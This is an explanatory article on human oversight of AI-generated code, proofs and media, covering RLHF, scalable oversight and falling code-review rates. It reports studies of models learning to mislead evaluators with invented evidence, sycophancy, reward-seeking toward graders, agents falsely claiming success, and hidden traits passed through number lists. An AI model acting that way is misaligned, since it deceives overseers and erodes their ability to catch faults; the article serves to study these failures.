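# Oversight of AI-generated code, proofs, media and simulations that people cannot fully understand

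## What does it mean that people cannot fully understand a model's output?

Human oversight of generative AI means having people judge what an AI model produces, with the power to reject, correct or stop it. A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large collection of examples and produces new material of the same kind. The model's output can be text, computer code, a mathematical proof, an image, a video or a simulation. The person or group responsible for judging it is the overseer. Oversight assumes that the overseer can tell a good output from a bad one. This assumption is safe for a short paragraph or a few lines of code, but much less safe for a program of a hundred thousand lines.

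Language models, which write text and code, first learn by predicting the next word or word fragment in documents from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage called post-training (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). People use their judgement during that stage, and again when they use the finished model and have to decide whether to accept the result.

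### Judging outputs in training and in use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's ratings, score highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out an early version on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these picks by giving each clip a score. If the scores are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

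exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the reward model gives two behaviours equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%, and if the first scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. The system then trained on the reward model's scores, which could cover far more behaviour than anyone could watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. They didn't need to know how to control the robot, because they only had to recognise a backflip.

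Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings from about 33,000 prompts. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise its predicted score, using 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. But their preferences were also the main measure of success. This kind of training does not penalize faults that raters cannot see, so the model may not learn to avoid them.

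Approval in use works differently, because a person judges one particular output before it takes effect. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in software companies. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, writes a change to a program. Automated checks confirm that the code follows the rules of its language, that the program still builds and that the existing tests pass. Then a person signs off. That person has to judge what the checks leave open, which is whether the tests were sufficient, whether the design is sound and whether the change does what it was meant to do. Yet the company's records show the same approval whether the reviewer studied the code or only glanced at the results of the checks.

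### Four reasons understanding fails

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) names two obstacles to human evaluation, the cost of doing it often and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. Complexity covers several situations, and more time or more experts will fix some of them but won't help with others.

Sometimes people cannot fully understand a model's output because there is too much of it to read. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how Claude delivered over 800 fixes to one class of software errors in April 2026. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A competent engineer could presumably follow any one of those fixes but would struggle to follow all of them in the same month.

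In other cases the overseer lacks the expertise. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of people without medical training seeking sound medical advice from a language model. The model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on much outdated and debunked material, and a layperson cannot directly tell which an answer is based on.

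An argument can also be too long to hold in mind, even for someone with the right training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of identifying the largest risks of carrying out a hundred-page design document. A reader may understand every page and still miss the answer, because it depends on how many pairs of pages interact, such as page 12 and page 80.

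The property that matters may not be visible in the output at all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional cleaning robot that could hide a mess under the rug, leaving a floor that looks clean. Someone could still find the mess by lifting the rug. But a camera recording and a generated video could in principle be identical in every pixel, and an overseer would then need evidence from outside the file to determine where the video came from.

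### Understanding, verifying and trusting

A person understands an output if they can reconstruct what it does, how it does it and how it could fail. Romanchuk and Bondar define a reviewer's *capacity* in nearly the same way, but add that it depends on time, attention and access to the underlying material, so an expert with two minutes per decision may have none. Verifying an output is narrower than understanding it, because the overseer establishes only that one stated property holds. Trusting the source means accepting an output because of where it came from, for instance because the same tool has worked well for years.

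Suppose a program returns a million names in alphabetical order. An overseer who understands the result can explain how the program sorted them. But an overseer can verify the order without knowing the method, by comparing each name with the next, which takes 999,999 comparisons. This check covers only the property that someone thought to specify. An empty list would also pass it, so the overseer must also check that the program returned the same million names it received.

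People can easily mistake trust for verification. Romanchuk and Bondar give the example of a short piece of code that accepts an agent's work if the agent's report contains the words "tests: pass". The agent may have run the tests, or it may have written those words without running anything. A company that relies on this code is trusting the agent's account, although the company's records will show a completed check.

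How much it matters that people cannot understand an output depends partly on whether they can check every property they care about. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless. This is too strong for the list of names, since two simple checks cover everything a user could want from it. The claim is far more plausible for the paper's own subject, the code and experiments companies use to build new AI systems, because nobody has written down every property that matters there.

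### When checking is easier than producing

Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand means dividing by one prime after another until the twenty-third, 83, works. Checking the answer takes a single multiplication, 83 × 97. The difference in effort grows quickly with larger numbers, because multiplication stays fast while the known methods of factoring on ordinary computers become much slower. The checker does not need to know how anyone found the factors.

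In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they could not build. Leike concedes exceptions from cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and writing one's own signature is easier than deciding whether a given signature is genuine.

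The security of a large program is a more troublesome exception. If someone points to a flaw and supplies an input that triggers it, a reviewer can confirm it by running the program. The claim that the program has *no* exploitable flaw is harder to check, because it covers every possible input and every way the parts might interact, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. An AI model might write the program in an afternoon and leave a reviewer with months of work. Leike uses a similar case, a whole code base with subtle bugs, and proposes that a second model point out suspected bugs for a person to confirm. This makes part of the review easy again, but he acknowledges that it does not help with bugs the second model misses. A formal proof can sometimes settle a claim about all inputs, provided that someone can state the claim precisely.

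The ease of checking depends on the claim as much as on the output. An overseer might have to approve both "these two numbers multiply to 8,051" and "this program is safe to install". Multiplying the numbers settles the first claim, but there is no similarly quick test for the second.

### Control

Control here means being able to notice a fault in an output and act on it in time. Including a person in the process does not guarantee it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists ways human oversight can fail: the person may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work or lack the authority to stop it. Only some of these are failures of understanding, since an engineer who understands a fault still lacks control if they cannot block the release.

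Romanchuk and Bondar worry about the reverse case, authority without understanding. They use the term "responsibility vacuum" for when an irreversible decision has gone through and no single person or body had both the right to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Judgment can also come too late. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei note that people might eventually judge an economic policy by watching growth over several years, but by then the policy has had its effect.

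Law and official guidance rely heavily on this kind of control. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address anomalies, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calls human review a "load-bearing premise" of current AI governance. Some AI safety researchers use "AI control" more narrowly, for techniques designed to work even if a model tries to subvert them.

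### Scalable oversight

Research on these difficulties is called scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted since Amodei and colleagues introduced it in 2016. They were concerned with a shortage of time. In their example of an office-cleaning robot, the ideal test was how happy a user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so developers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and those checks miss things. They mainly suggested combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones, and having the system learn when the quick ones can replace the thorough ones. In this version of the problem, a person who spent the few hours could judge the result correctly.

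Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei dropped that assumption two years later. They described tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can take in enough to judge the system's behaviour. In their proposal, iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next, harder round. In experiments on five small algorithmic puzzles, models trained this way learned nearly as fast as models trained on correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiments did not test whether people can split real problems this way.

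By 2022, scalable oversight was defined by the gap in ability between AI systems and the people overseeing them. Bowman and colleagues describe it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and they want supervision to stay reliable even if a model is deliberately misleading its overseers. In a talk a few months later, Leike explained the concern that AI systems take on harder tasks each year, while people's ability to reliably evaluate the results unaided does not grow to match. The newer sense has since replaced the older one so thoroughly that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with the question of how to supervise systems more capable than their evaluators. Scalable oversight now means methods for keeping human judgement of AI outputs reliable as the systems become more capable than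 the people judging them.

### Does volume defeat overseers before difficulty does?

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before that output exceeds what experts can understand, and that the field has been preparing for the later problem. Anthropic's figures show why someone might think so. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's code base, and in the second quarter of that year the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company cautions that lines of code measure quantity, so the true gain in productivity is almost certainly smaller, but quantity is the relevant measure for a reviewer.

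Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace, whereas The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it already has. The same article reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded roughly one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and was handling 275 million a week by mid-2026. These figures show how fast the supply of code is growing, but they are weak evidence of how much goes unread, because many commits never needed a second reader.

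Romanchuk and Bondar argue that approval can reflect understanding as long as decisions arrive no faster than a person can meaningfully check them. When decisions exceed that rate by a large enough factor, reviewers have too little time to work out what each change does, and they start approving changes based on substitutes such as passed tests. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automated tests then makes the problem worse, because it gives hurried reviewers more reasons not to open the code. They reason from assumptions and do not measure where the threshold lies. An experiment could check whether extra tests really lead reviewers to read less of the code.

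Scientific publishing is under similar strain. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. In data from a major submission system, the share of invited reviewers who agreed to review fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Generative AI cannot explain all of that decline, which began years before such tools were common. The paper also presents a mathematical model of what happens when AI makes papers easier to write. In the model, editors cannot see quality directly, so they rely partly on signs that take effort to produce, such as the ambition of a project. When AI reduces that effort, weaker work can imitate stronger work. Reviewers then spend more of their time on papers that yield little, and respond by offering less time. Past a certain point, the total amount of verified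 knowledge stops growing and may fall, even though scientists are producing more. This would not happen if editors could observe quality directly.

That last result suggests that volume and difficulty are less separate than Bodkin and colleagues' ordering implies. Overseers can manage a large volume of output if they can quickly tell which items deserve attention, but the volume becomes dangerous when they have trouble telling. Volume also does not come first in every case. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of correct and flawed solutions in fields such as medicine and mathematics, that checking a single AI-written solution is often hard even for specialists.

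The two problems have different remedies. An organisation can restore the balance between G and H by hiring reviewers or slowing the agents down, if it is willing to pay, but more reading time will not help a layperson tell which medical study was debunked. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published work on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no documented case of a leading AI company using the existing scalable oversight protocols in production.

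## What goes wrong when the overseer cannot judge the output?

RLHF rewards approval, so a wrong answer that looks right gets the same reward as a correct one. If overseers missed errors at random, this would mostly slow training down. But people miss some kinds of error more often than others, and training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so the model can raise its score by making fewer of the errors that people catch and more of the ones they miss.

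### How much an approval is worth

Suppose a share p of a model's outputs is correct. The overseer accepts correct outputs at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the false acceptance rate. The chance that an approved output is correct is then

P(correct | approved) = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its overseer accepts 90% of its correct outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the overseer approves 720 correct ones and 60 wrong ones, so the approval rate is 78% and 92% of the approved outputs are correct. If further training changes nothing except to make the wrong outputs more convincing, so that the overseer accepts 60% of them, the overseer approves the same 720 correct outputs but 120 wrong ones. The approval rate rises to 84%, while the share of approved outputs that are correct falls to 86%.

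A model that is right 80% of the time produces four correct outputs for every wrong one. Among the outputs the overseer approves, the ratio is at first twelve to one, so 92% are correct. After the extra training, the ratio is only six to one, yet a company that tracked only approval would record the training as progress. For 92% of approved outputs to be correct again, the model would have to be right 89% of the time instead of 80%. If the overseer accepted wrong outputs as readily as correct ones, the ratio would stay at four to one and the review would achieve nothing.

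### An experiment with real evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training raises the false acceptance rate. The study used two small models, far weaker than those of 2026, and two tasks with known answers. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for that problem, an average of 34.

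For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to train one for the programming task. In a pilot study, people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

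They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, and ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs of their own. Correct judgements earned higher pay. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Correctness barely changed with training, but the evaluators' judgements did:

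| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness does not explain the change. Those programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the benchmark's tests. On the question-answering task, the trained model invented more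 convincing evidence and defended its wrong answers more consistently.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, which is possible only where someone already has the answers. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less. They concluded that the flawed reward had caused the problem.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later reported serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model did not receive the passage at all. In re-runs of the original set-up, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Roughly a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

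Chandna and colleagues fixed one of the three settings, which used the Chatbot Arena reward, by using a newer model, supplying the full passages and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking. They did not repeat the human study. They report that the original team defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation.

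The evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained, but we can no longer use the experiment to estimate how often normal RLHF has this effect. It is better evidence about an extreme case, in which the model cannot find the right answer and the judge could not recognise it, so the model can only learn to be more persuasive. In the repaired version, the model could get more reward by answering correctly.

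### Approval and accuracy in newer models

OpenAI met a version of this problem in April 2025, when it released a ChatGPT update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) recounts that the automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user. It relied on the users' approval and released the update. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but it cannot isolate their effect because it changed several things at once.

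*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the share of responses that received the top rating rose sharply to more than 80%, but misleading language also became more common. On a set of political questions, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) rose by about 4% to 10%.

People may also prefer a less accurate assistant even when it hasn't been trained on their ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. It was right 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when told to agree with the user. About 400 people then used one version each, either to discuss a policy or to improve an email. They found the accuracy-first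 version less satisfying and less respectful than the others, and their ratings did not clearly separate the version with no special instructions from the one told to agree. The accuracy test was separate, so these people were not approving wrong answers to factual questions. But a developer who trained the model on their ratings would move it away from the most accurate version.

Preference training does not always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training a model on persuasive text increased how far it shifted people's attitudes, but then adding preference training had no measurable further effect. The experiment measured attitudes, so it does not show whether preference training makes factual errors harder to spot.

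Automated graders create a similar incentive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tracked OpenAI's o3 model through part of its training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's behaviour increasingly matched the grader's preferences over those of other authorities, a tendency related to cheating on tests.

### Training data with nothing for a reader to find

A better-informed reader could have caught most of the errors described so far. But in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, where expertise does not help because the data look meaningless to everyone.

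*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A developer instructs one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The developer then trains a second model, the student, on thousands of the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same underlying model as the teacher and never sees the instruction about the animal. Yet when asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for certain animals in the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B.

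A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can come to resemble the teacher on other subjects too. The mathematical explanation depends on both models starting from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Under suitable conditions, a training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the one the teacher's weights moved in.

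Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it could vanish when they changed the standing instructions between training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions used in training but in 13% without them, close to the 9% of an untrained model. They concluded that the effect was a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that reduces computation by training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights.

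Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. With far more data, however, training all the weights also passed on the preference. Penalties that keep a model close to its starting point also strengthened the effect, although developers might expect them to prevent it.

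Subliminal learning does not require the teacher and student to be the same model, but it is much stronger when they are. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) worked mainly with very small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in a control group, and the typical gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students beat every control, typically by less than one point.

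Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the originals. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in one family of models and 5–36% in another. A statistician might therefore notice that some numbers appear too often, but would have no way to infer a preference for bears from them.

A human reader finds the lists from a biased teacher and an ordinary one equally acceptable, so t and f are the same and approval carries no information. An overseer would do better to find out which model wrote the data and to test the student afterwards, though tests can also miss the bias. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the name of their own model, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

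### Approving what one cannot assess

When a person approves a flawed output for use, its flaws can start to have effects. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. For some participants, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. When these participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant persuaded them only 21% of the time on the last question. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, and an assistant that had always been right was no more persuasive, at 38%. Without feedback, participants could not tell good advice from bad by talking to the assistant, even after several conversations.

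Models often give users no sign of doubt when they are wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), where most errors were mistakes in reading images, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that does not exist. On factual questions, its stated confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of whether it was right.

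Small error rates add up when people build on approved work. If a system has ten approved components whose faults are independent, the figures from the formula give a chance of about 45% that all ten are correct when f is 30%, and about 21% when f is 60%. A fault can also enter the next model because, as Feng and colleagues note, language models now write, filter and label training data for other models.

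Faults become harder to correct as they spread. If an accounting program rounds payments wrongly for a year, fixing the code takes minutes, but someone must find and correct every invoice, tax return and report that used the figures. Deleting faulty examples from a training set does not remove what a model has already learned from them, so the developer may have to retrain it. OpenAI needed only about a day to withdraw its sycophantic update because the fault was in a single model and the company still had the previous version.

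### Engines, drugs and compilers

People have long controlled things they do not fully understand. Patients took aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it works. Most drivers could not explain how their engine works, and programmers rarely read the machine instructions a compiler produces from their code. One could argue that overseers should likewise ask whether AI outputs work and not worry about how.

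The argument is strong where failures show up quickly and people can trace them to their cause. A driver notices when the engine stalls. A drug trial can reveal a benefit or a harm by comparing patients who received the drug with similar patients who did not, even if nobody knows how the drug works. Jones and colleagues' participants soon became wary of the bad assistant when they learned the right answers. Feedback may matter for AI agents as well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied how often agents report success on tasks they have failed. Two Anthropic models did so in about 30–35% of their failures, and other models did so more often. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the rate fell to 3%, although the paper cautions that other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

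Testing also works better when people use the same thing that was tested. Today's aspirin tablet contains the same compound as last year's, so a good record is evidence about the next tablet. A language model may write a program nobody has seen before, and its developer may replace the model a month later. The model's record is therefore weaker evidence, particularly on unfamiliar tasks.

Another difference from drug testing is that a model trained on approval can change in exactly the ways its evaluators fail to notice, so the check may become less reliable the longer the developer uses it for training. A molecule does not change in response to what doctors look for, though a drug company might design a trial to make its product look good, which is one reason regulators review the evidence themselves.

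Drivers and patients usually rely on people who understand more than they do. Engineers know how an engine's parts work and why they wear out, and a manufacturer or regulator can order a recall. A developer can withdraw an AI model too, but nobody can yet explain its individual answers in as much detail.

Compilers meet most of these conditions. Programmers use them on millions of programs every day, they follow written rules, and specialists can inspect both the rules and the results. But in 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that someone could alter a compiler to plant a secret entrance in other programs, and to copy the alteration into later versions of itself, while the source code looked normal. Programmers still use compilers, with good reason, but as with the number lists, reading the source code would not have revealed the problem.

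The case for controlling a model without understanding its output therefore depends on the task. A shop that uses a model to sort customer emails can count the misdirected ones each evening and switch back to the old system the next morning. Someone who follows a model's thirty-year pension plan may not learn that it was wrong until there is little time left to save.

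## How much can people still catch by reading AI-written code?

Programmers were checking each other's code by reading it long before AI could write code. A programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposal to change the code, and a colleague compares the old lines with the new ones. The colleague can comment on particular lines, ask for corrections or approve the change. Once someone merges the pull request, the change becomes part of the program.

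Code review catches fewer bugs than people expect. In 2013 Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied it at Microsoft, where developers said they did it mainly to find defects. Only a small share of the review comments concerned defects, and most of those were minor slips in logic. Reviewers more often suggested clearer code, and reading also helped them keep up with how the program was changing. Bodkin and colleagues note that the reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. They also cite a 2014 study in which participation in review predicted how many defects turned up after release. This doesn't prove that reading prevented defects, because careful teams may both review more and write better code.

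Reviewers need information that the changed lines do not contain. Suppose a pull request deletes a line that rejects negative payments. The deletion is harmless if another part of the program already rejects them, but a serious fault if not. To find out, the reviewer has to know the rest of the program or ask the author. If an AI model wrote the change, the person who submitted it may not know either.

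### Faster writing, same speed of reading

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. At Anthropic, the figure was in the low single digits before February 2025. The company counts only merged lines that it can trace to Claude, and other software produced some of the rest, so people typed less of the code than the figure implies.

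Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck at the company. It explains the problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only so much, because the other parts still take as long as before. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If a model makes the writing eight times faster, the total falls to an hour and a half, and review grows from a fifth of the work to two-thirds. Even if the writing took no time, the change would still take an hour. To go faster, a company has to review faster, review less or hand some of the reviewing to machines. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

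### Review in public AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues measured how much attention people give to code in public AI projects on GitHub. They studied 224 organisations, including every public repository (a project's collection of code) from 179 AI developers but only the AI projects from 45 larger organisations, such as Google and Microsoft. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted). To treat old and new pull requests alike, they counted only activity within eight weeks of submission.

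They identified AI-written code by the traces that some tools leave, such as a signature in the record of a change. By mid-2026, they found such traces in 17% of pull requests. Many tools leave no trace, so this figure is a minimum, and the group without detected AI use certainly contains some AI-written code. They also separated out 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter.

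| Pull requests | Share a person reviewed, early 2024 | June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| Bulk accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

Outside the bulk accounts, people still reviewed most pull requests. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. A few very busy projects may therefore explain the gap.

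The bulk accounts matter more each year because their share of merged pull requests has risen from about 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues did not examine what these accounts submitted, and some of it may be routine updates that need little review. In projects active throughout the study, people reviewed 44% of the bulk accounts' pull requests in June 2026, so much of the overall fall to 20% comes from newer or less active projects.

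Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, mostly because pull requests got longer. The study's monthly totals imply that reviewed pull requests without detected AI use averaged about 370 changed lines in early 2024 and 600 in June 2026. Comments per pull request fell less, from about 1.4 to 1.1. The line counts include automatically generated files, so some of the extra length may be material nobody would have read in 2024 either.

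Fewer comments do not necessarily mean that reviewers understand less. A reviewer who understands a change and finds nothing wrong has little reason to comment. Comments would also become rarer if models made fewer small mistakes, or if automated reviewers dealt with those mistakes first. People also discuss code in meetings and chats that GitHub does not record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from coding agents. About 13,000 had a recorded review, and in 59% of those, only other agents took part. But the paper cautions that people may have inspected some of those without a recorded review and left no comment.

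More discussion is just as hard to interpret. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The reviewers may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more correction. Bodkin and colleagues treat falling comment rates as a reason to investigate a project, and accept that steady rates would not prove that people understand the code.

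### A company that doubled its output

Testing whether thinner review lets more faults through requires looking at what happens after code is merged. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The researchers estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1. The range is wide because part of the increase came for all developers at once in early 2026, and the data do not show how much of that part was due to AI. The lower estimate attributes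 none of it to AI, and the higher estimate attributes all of it.

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, which, with the tripled total, implies that the number no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while the share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

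Yet reversions, which are changes that cancel an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests than before. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, and nothing had replaced them, the share would probably have risen. The automated reviewers may have caught those faults, or the models may have made fewer of them. Human reviewers may also never have caught many, as the Microsoft study suggests.

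Reversions are a limited measure of quality, however, because engineers revert a change when they notice that it has caused trouble and decide that removing it is easier than repairing it. They will quickly revert a change that stops customers from logging in, but not one that opens a security hole nobody has found yet, and they usually keep code that works but makes the program harder to maintain. They may also repair a fault with a further change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at this company, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old faults or new ones, although developers did not follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features.

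The share of changes that are reverted can also stay the same while the number grows. If a company used to revert 20 of every 1,000 changes a month and now reverts 40 of 2,000, the share is still 2%, but its customers may run into twice as many failures. At the company in the study, the number of reversions per developer grew by a factor of about 1.4. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out harm that appears more slowly. Their evidence also comes from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

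### What happens to the reader

People who review AI output all day may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of it in 11,429 GitHub reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

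Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this, partly because the reviewers whose approval rose most also cut back most on comments. But an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The agents also received updates during the study. Approving more of their code would be reasonable if it had improved, but the researchers had no measure of whether it did.

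Interviews give a better idea of what developers do instead of reading the code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers often read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and they skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd. In areas they didn't know well, they tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

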